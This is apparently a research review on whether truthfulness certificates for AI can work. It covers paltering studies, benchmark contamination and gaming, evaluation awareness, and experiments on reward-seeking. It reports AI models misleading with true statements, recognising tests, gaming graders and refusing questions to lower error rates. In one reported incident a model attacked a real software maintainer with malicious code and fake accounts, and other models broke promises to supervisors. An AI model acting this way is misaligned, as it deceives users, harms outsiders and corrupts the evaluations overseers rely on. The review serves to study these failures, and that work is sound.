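The rule confining the model to accurate information cut the rise in belief by more than 60%. Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier persuasive effect, even though the share of false claims had fallen by about three-quarters.

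Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. This is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not count misleading truths. The model may have paltered more under the rule, or only as much as before, since most of its claims were accurate even without the rule. The overall result counts against the strongest form of the objection, that all the harm moves elsewhere. But the rule was only an instruction, and a developer who trained a system for months to persuade people without stating falsehoods might produce one that palters much more effectively.

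The fourth experiment showed that a count of falsehoods can be a poor predictor of harm. It compared four models that were then among the most advanced, all with permission to invent evidence. When told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A certifier that counted falsehoods would have ranked Claude well ahead of the other two, but Claude raised belief the most of the three, by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for Grok and 16.1 for Gemini. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, made false claims only 3.6% of the time and lowered belief by 14 points, because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

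These models misled people because the researchers told them to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied what happens when the incentive comes from training. They tested small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. The models acted as shop assistants who had information about the products, while customers could see only the prices. After the training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but paltering (misleading with true statements) had increased by 57.8%. The loss associated with paltering, measured by how well customers' purchases suited them, also grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it more harmful than unsupported claims, vague wording or empty rhetoric.

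This supports the premise that commercial incentives can produce misleading truths, but the training also produced plain falsehoods. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one model falsely claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. That model would probably have failed a truthfulness test. Liang and colleagues did not penalise falsehoods, so nobody knows whether the same incentive would have produced even more paltering if they had.

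Other experiments leave the same question open. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a video-game character that misled players by misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of cases. Fact-checking could not have caught the misdirection, but the character's makers had built it to deceive, so it shows what is possible rather than what systems tend to do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI players announced their next moves in a strategy game. Their announcements were dishonest 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when they did. The researchers compared each announcement with the move that followed, so an accurate but misleading announcement would have counted as honest.

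None of these studies shows that a rule against falsehoods made a system mislead people more with true statements. This effect remains plausible, but the best available experiment suggests that such a rule reduces harm overall, at least at first.

### Does trust make people easier to mislead?

Indirect harm requires that people who trust a system more are also easier to mislead. Across the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, whichever side the model argued for, by about 5.4 points for each additional standard deviation of trust. If trust caused this difference, a certificate would have to raise trust by well over one standard deviation to cancel the 7-point benefit of the rule against falsehoods, which would be a very large effect for a label. This comparison is rough because people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other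 reasons.

The first experiment also gives reason to doubt that crude lies teach people to be careful. It used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and 26.5% of the claims the model made in favor of conspiracy theories were false. Trust in AI still rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose model had argued for a theory, compared with 0.37 among those whose model had argued against it. Lies that people don't notice can't teach them to be careful, so a standard that removed such lies might not remove much of a warning.

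In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session in October 2021, a questioner put a related objection to Evans and colleagues. The questioner feared that politicians and company bosses would set up prestigious bodies to certify AI as truthful, and that in practice these bodies would reward systems for repeating an official line. Biased systems would then sound sensible and carry an official seal, whereas without such bodies, AI systems might talk so much obvious nonsense that few people would believe them.

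The group replied that the questioner was too confident that people would otherwise learn to distrust AI. Systems that constantly state blatant falsehoods are not very useful, so developers would make them fairly accurate on uncontroversial subjects anyway. Some people would also find AI persuasive because of its style, just as human charlatans keep devoted followers. And if AI systems repeatedly deceived people, regulation would probably follow, so without a careful standard, people may end up with a careless one. The questioner largely accepted this, but expected regulation inspired by *Truthful AI* to be only slightly better than what would happen anyway. A biased certifier could still do harm, but the rise in trust that Costello and colleagues later measured supports the group's doubt that people would learn to distrust AI.

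### Testing for misleading truths

A certifier could test for paltering directly, but few tests exist to build on. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, of deception in language models. All 50 test for made-up content, nine test for omission, and only three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. One reason is that omission and misleading framing are harder to score. Evaluators can't detect an omission without deciding what the system should have said, or misleading framing without judging what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues recommend pairing each factual test with versions that check whether the system reported all the relevant facts and presented them fairly.

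Some researchers have begun to build such tools. *DECOR* (2026) compares a model's response with the facts it was given to find those it left out, distorted, avoided or obscured. This suits a shop assistant with a known list of product features better than a general conversation, where nobody has a complete list of relevant facts. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) uses two separate sets of grading instructions, one for materially false statements and one for drawing the user's attention to innocent explanations for something the system did wrong. A certifier could grade the same way and publish both scores, so that a low rate of falsehoods would not hide a high rate of misdirection.

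The second score would be easier to dispute. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering and similar faults, the participants agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). An AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. A certifier could therefore defend its verdicts on blatant paltering, but developers would have good grounds to contest many of its other verdicts.

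A certifier could avoid these arguments by measuring what people believe before and after they use a system, as Costello and colleagues did. This would detect harm from omission, implication and emotional appeal without anyone labeling individual sentences. But the method would work only for questions whose answers the evaluators already knew, and testing each system would probably require hundreds of participants.

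## How can a developer pass the test without making the system more truthful?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A truthfulness score is informative at first because systems that state few falsehoods in a test generally state few in ordinary use. But other things also raise the score, such as having seen the questions before. Making a system more truthful is rarely easy, so once a certificate depends on the score, developers will look for easier ways to raise it.

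No public scheme appears to certify truthfulness, so the evidence comes from benchmarks that developers use to compare and advertise their models. Most of these benchmarks measure programming, general knowledge or popularity with users. The evidence shows how a developer can inflate a score, but not how often developers would do so to win a truthfulness certificate.

### Learning the questions

Language models learn from large amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of a published test. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a system answers 4% of factual questions falsely, and half of a test's 1,000 questions were in its training data along with the right answers. If it gets all of those right, its error rate on the test falls to 2%. In ordinary use, where people ask millions of other questions, the rate stays at almost 4%.

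The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. The problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the unfixed code, and it passes if its fix satisfies automatic checks that it cannot see. Developers routinely quoted their scores when they launched new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same.

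OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing tactics to draw out whatever they remembered. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini recited both, including the line numbers.

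The other reason is that many of the checks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a specific function name that the report never mentioned, so correct repairs failed.

These faults gave an advantage to a model that had seen the original repair, because it would know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a later release of the software that introduced the parameter the checks required. The review found about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a model that failed all of them could not have scored above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

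If a truthfulness test had mistakes in its answer key, a system that had learned the key would outscore one that knew the facts. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that its test of short factual questions has an error rate of about 3%, so a score well above 97% would be a reason to suspect that a system had learned the key.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for abandoning the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated test can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI's evidence counted against its own model too, and it later criticized SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if only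 200 were broken, the lower of its two counts, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. The model could have passed some of those without memorizing answers, because some broken tasks accepted incomplete repairs.

One way to detect contamination is to rewrite the questions. A system that has memorised a riddle, rather than understood it, may give the textbook answer even after someone changes the key condition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either answered the familiar version of an altered question or accepted a false premise. This figure is an approximate one from an AI judge, and a model can accept a false premise without having memorised the question.

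The same study also provides a baseline without contamination, because its questions were new. Each question came with close variants, and among the 12 best models, reliability on the originals and on the variants differed by at most 4.5 percentage points. If a certifier found a much larger gap between a published test and a careful rewrite of it, contamination would be a likely explanation. Keeping the questions secret would make contamination less likely, but it would not stop developers from using the other methods below.

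### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model *i* a strength π_i and assumes that

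P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the weeks before it launched its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten over a similar period. A company that did this could see all the scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena, and they disclose that they began the study after a frustrating experience with one of their own submissions.

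Choosing the best score exaggerates quality even if the variants are identical, because every score contains some luck. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that each score differs from its true value by a random error that follows the normal bell curve. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

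1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46

On average, the best of the 27 variants scores 2.0 standard errors above its true value. The excess is 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty, so a developer gets most of the benefit from the first few attempts.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high.

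LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer who keeps the higher score is exploiting that noise. A stronger objection is that the effect is small and temporary. LMArena calculates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this bonus disappears as new votes come in. It also disputes a simulation in which private testing added far more, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

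LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits everyone. Real variants do differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. How much of such a lead is genuine depends on how much the variants really differ compared with the noise. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the test has a standard error of σ, then on average the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average variant is

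τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two are equal, half of the lead is real and half is luck. With near-identical variants, almost all of it is luck.

Luck could matter more for a pass/fail certificate than for a ranking. Suppose a system gives false answers to 5% of questions and the certifier allows 4% on a test of 1,000 questions. A single version has about an 8% chance of passing. If the developer can submit 27 equally flawed versions whose errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one passes without any tampering with the test.

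Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, without letting developers withdraw any, and limit how many variants a developer may test at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately. It marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. New votes remove the advantage a variant gained by luck, because that luck does not carry over to them. They do not remove the advantage of a variant that is better at winning votes without being more truthful.

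### Testing one version and releasing another

Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a firm could give the certifier one version of a system and release a different one. Something similar happened on the Arena in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that the launch announcement advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

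LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for features such as length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. The ranks somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two versions, because many models on the site have nearly the same score.

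Meta denied doing anything improper. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a spokesperson who called the model "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, rejected a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to services still setting up the models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But the entry did not mention that the freely available model might perform differently. LMArena thought Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

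Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Meta's announcement was literally accurate but still left many people with a false impression of the model they could download. A truthfulness certificate could mislead in the same way if a developer displayed it beside a whole family of models when the certifier had tested only one.

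Many current systems can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. A developer could earn a certificate with a model at its highest setting and then make a lower setting the default for the same model. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered a group of four similar questions correctly on every one of several tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 67.6% of the groups at its highest setting but only 35.3% at a low one. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the figures were 80.5% and 63.1%. Users could not tell which setting was tested from a certificate that gave only the model's name. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, even if the software is unchanged.

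The Arena now requires a developer who submits a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the submitted and released versions are identical, and it removes the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ. This makes substitution riskier, but someone still has to notice the difference. Technical proofs of what a developer has built or tested might reduce the need for trust. But Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that existing proofs rest on simplified assumptions about the real world. They say this leaves loopholes that dishonest developers can exploit, and that people then trust the verification more than they should.

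### Exploiting the scoring rule

Sometimes a developer can pass by changing how a system answers without changing what it has learned. The simplest way is to pad its answers with obvious truths. If the developer adds only true statements until the system makes *k* times as many claims, the falsehood rate is divided by *k*, so the developer can calculate how much filler a given pass mark requires. To get from 5% to 2%, the system needs to make two and a half times as many claims.

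A certifier can defeat padding by counting falsehoods per question answered, but this gives the developer a reason to make the system answer less. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions, of which a system gets 9 wrong, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 41 wrong. Its error rate is 5%. If it refuses all the hard questions, it makes 9 errors in 900 answers, a rate of 1%. Users are spared 41 falsehoods but also lose 59 correct answers.

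Refusing hard questions may be worthwhile, for instance if they are about drug doses and users can ask a pharmacist instead. If the system refuses the same questions after release, it has become more truthful, though less informative. If the developer later removes the refusals because customers complain, it has gamed the test. A certifier that published the refusal rate beside the falsehood rate would at least let users see how often the system refuses questions to keep its error rate low.

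Hedging is harder to judge. Under the negligence standard, a cautious statement counts less against a system than a flat assertion. A system that ended every answer with a note that it might be mistaken could lower its penalty without helping anyone decide which answers to check. Hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so these figures don't show whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

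Many benchmarks have the opposite fault, because they reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a system's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however unlikely the guess is to be right. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Under the tenth's rubric, admitting ignorance could still score lower than a passable answer containing a falsehood.

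To remove the incentive, a test must subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). If the certifier wants systems to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, it sets t = k/(1 + k) and solves for the penalty:

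k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, which is a slip, since a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which records refusals separately from errors. The table applies the penalties to these results and adds a hypothetical system that never answers.

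| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% | 0% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% | 100% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. A penalty of only about 0.04 points per wrong answer would make their scores equal. This comparison is a little unfair to both models because neither was tested under such a penalty, and a system that knew about it might decline to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold with each question.

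The last column shows that a penalty alone is not enough for a certificate, because a system that never answers beats both models. The certifier would also have to require a minimum number of right answers.

Other benchmarks can undermine even a certifier that scores its own test correctly. OpenAI argues that one good test of hallucination has little effect while hundreds of established benchmarks reward guessing. A developer who wanted both a truthfulness certificate and high scores on those benchmarks would have a reason to tune a cautious version of its system for the certifier and a version that guesses more for the benchmarks, and customers might then get the version that guesses more.

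### Pleasing the judge

Someone or something has to decide which answers are false. If a system states falsehoods at a rate *e* and the judge overlooks a share *m* of them, the measured rate is about

e × (1 − m)

ignoring any true answers that the judge wrongly rejects. With a true rate of 5% and a judge who misses a fifth of the falsehoods, the test shows 4%. The developer can bring this down to 2% by halving the system's falsehoods. But if its falsehoods become more convincing, so that the judge misses three-fifths of them, the test also shows 2%. The certifier cannot tell these cases apart from the score.

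A developer can do this unintentionally. To make systems truthful, Evans and colleagues suggest, among other methods, rewarding them when people judge their statements true. But this training also rewards false statements that people fail to recognise as false. Evans and colleagues expect the problem to become more serious as systems make claims that people cannot easily assess. It occurred in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, where the shop assistants misled customers more after training on human ratings.

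Automated judges also have weaknesses. Kalai and colleagues note that language models often do the grading and may sometimes accept an incorrect bluff. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge and had a second model audit its work. The audit found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible. But it looked at answers the judge had failed, so it could not reveal wrong answers the judge had passed, which are the ones a truthfulness certifier would most need to audit.

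Judges can also react to an answer's wording. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, at first rejected some multiple-choice answers from Llama 4 Scout because the model had added a few extra words. When the company began to accept phrases such as "The best answer is A", Scout's score on its overall index rose from 36 to 43, The Decoder reported. The correction was fair because the first score was too low. But the model had not changed, so a developer who knew a judge's preferences about wording could gain several points without teaching the system any new facts.

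### When one right answer is not enough

Even with new questions and a sound judge, a test can make a system look better than it is if each question is asked only once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Kelly and colleagues measured this by having each model answer their 544 questions six times each. They wrote the questions in 136 groups of four, and those in each group required the same skill and differed only in details such as names, order or layout.

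The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure.

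Some of the drop is arithmetic. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

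Failures can also be narrow. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. A certifier that picked one question at random from such a group would miss the problem three times out of four. A developer who knew the exact wording of a test could correct the model's answer to that wording without correcting its answers to similar questions. Retaking the test would also give a model that answered inconsistently more chances to pass by luck.

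These figures do not estimate how often the models state falsehoods in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about images, such as miscounting objects. People answered 90.8% of a sample of the questions correctly. The study does show that models scoring 97% on a single try can differ greatly in consistency, which matters to anyone who asks a system the same kind of question every day.

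### When tuning to a test is not gaming

Much of this can happen without bad faith. Public tests end up in training data because developers collect public text, and OpenAI first noticed the contamination of SWE-bench Verified in its own models. Developers also usually finish a project with several candidate models and have to choose one. LMArena defends using its votes to make that choice. The Decoder reported that LMArena considers it "a positive thing" if testing before release helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

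A certifier can seldom prove what a developer intended, and users of an overrated system are equally misinformed whether or not the developer meant to game the test. It is more practical to check whether a gain on the test comes with a similar gain elsewhere. Singh and colleagues made a comparison like this by training three copies of a small model on data mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

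| Share of Arena data in training | Contests won on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of contests won more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with live voters. The effect could indeed be a different size with them. The third copy may also have become more useful to the people who visit the site. But a certifier would have been wrong to take its success on ArenaHard as a sign that it knew more.

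Tuning to a test can make a system more truthful if it changes a habit that applies beyond the test. Learning to say "I don't know" when unsure, for example, could help with any question, not just the ones a system has memorised answers to. The two OpenAI models in the earlier table had almost the same share of right answers on SimpleQA, but the more cautious one made about a third as many errors. If a developer achieved this by tuning to a test that penalised wrong answers, ordinary users could plausibly benefit, provided the released system kept the habit. It would also help if the test questions were a broad sample of what people ask and the developer had not seen them, because the surest way to do well would then be to get more things right.

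Partial improvement is probably the most common outcome, and it can still leave a certificate misleading. Suppose that tuning lowers a system's falsehood rate from 6% to 2% on the test but only to 5% in ordinary use. The developer has improved the product and can honestly quote the 2%. Before the tuning, users who caught half of the falsehoods accepted 3 per 100 answers. If the published rate were accurate, they could stop checking and accept only 2. At the actual rate of 5%, they would accept 5 if they stopped checking, and would have to catch at least two in five falsehoods to be no worse off than before.

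## Can a model behave better because it recognises the test?

A model can score too well even if its developer hasn't tried to game the test. Developers train models on scored tasks, and a certifier's questions may look more like those tasks than like ordinary conversation. If the model can tell the difference and behaves better when it detects a test, the certifier will measure better behaviour than users will get. Researchers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness". Carmakers have deliberately built cars that detected emissions tests, but a language model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it.

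Recognising a test does not distort the score unless it also changes the answers. Suppose that a model takes a share *r* of test questions for a test and mistakes a share *s* of ordinary questions for one. Its rate of falsehoods is f₁ when it takes the situation for a test and f₀ when it does not. The test then understates the rate in ordinary use by

(r − s) × (f₀ − f₁)

For example, a model might recognise 80% of test questions and mistake 10% of ordinary questions for a test. If it states falsehoods 2% of the time when it classifies a question as a test and 6% of the time otherwise, the certifier would measure a falsehood rate of 2.8%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 5.6%. The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from ordinary use, or if it answers the same way in both. Researchers have good evidence that models can often tell the difference, but much less evidence that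 they state fewer falsehoods as a result.

### How well models tell tests from ordinary use

Needham and others reported test recognition in openly available models in 2025. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for it inside six such models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity as a probe to measure how test-like any new prompt appeared to the model. They then tried the probe on 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations and 100 from MASK, a test of honesty, and repeated this with ten different samples.

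Given a random MASK prompt and a random casual chat prompt, the probe would rank the MASK prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures come from each model's best layer, and at some layers the probe did worse than chance. MASK prompts also differ from casual chat in subject and style, so the probe may have partly detected exam-like writing.

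The models seldom mentioned that they might be in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK prompts from each model, and an AI judge found no sign of test recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts the probe rated as most test-like. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the best correlation from random probes. A certifier who searched a model's answers for remarks about testing would therefore learn little about what the model had detected.

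Two of the models, from the Olmo family, have public versions from several stages of training. The distinction between tests and ordinary use was present before their developers trained them to act as assistants, and it became clearer after training on example answers. This supports the view that test recognition can develop unintentionally.

Commercial models can also recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, could tell the institute's tests from records of real use when asked to. Models recognise tests less often when nobody asks. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, signals inside Claude Mythos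 Preview suggested that it had noticed a possible test in about 29% of conversations in Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

### Good behaviour that testers could not interpret

In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real tendencies without substantial further experiments, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. A truthfulness certifier would need the same freedom to call a result inconclusive, because a scheme that allowed only a pass or a fail might certify a model on the basis of an uninterpretable result.

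OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that Astra kept within its authorised limits better than its predecessor did. It similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise tests. OpenAI also distinguishes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model that reasons about whether a question comes from an examiner does not invalidate its score if it then answers as usual.

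Both cases show that a model can recognise a test and behave well, but not that the recognition caused the good behaviour. A more capable model might be better at detecting tests and also better behaved for unrelated reasons. To find out, researchers have to change whether a model recognises the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

### The UK institute's investigation

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The attempted attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's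 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it attacked only because it believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

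With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked about an attack, saying that it would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped attacking only when they added an explicit instruction not to, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

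Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that would let it carry on. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI system, although human programmers use such assistants too.

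This shows that a test can mislead whether or not the model recognises it. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A certifier who relied on direct questions could get true answers from a model that behaves quite differently during a long task from what those answers suggest.

The evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not confidently credit the improvement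 to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

The replays can't settle whether a model behaves better because it recognises the test, since they varied the evidence about the target, not the evidence about whether anyone was judging the model. They do show that Mythos 5 misbehaved even when it had evidence that real people were involved. The newer models might have learned to respect limits, to recognise tests of whether they do, or both.

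In the same 100 scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, although in 89% it stated that its software tools were returning fabricated results. A model may behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody is at risk. Similarly, a model that took a conversation in a truthfulness test for fiction might state falsehoods it would not tell a real user, which would make its score too low.

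### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs more directly. They studied reinforcement learning in which rewards come from an automatic grader instead of people's ratings. A model trained this way can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

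To separate them, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

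| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The copies differed only in the documents they had learned from, so the documents caused the difference in honesty. The late version could be quite honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. The effect was much larger in the late version than in the early one, so continued training had apparently strengthened it.

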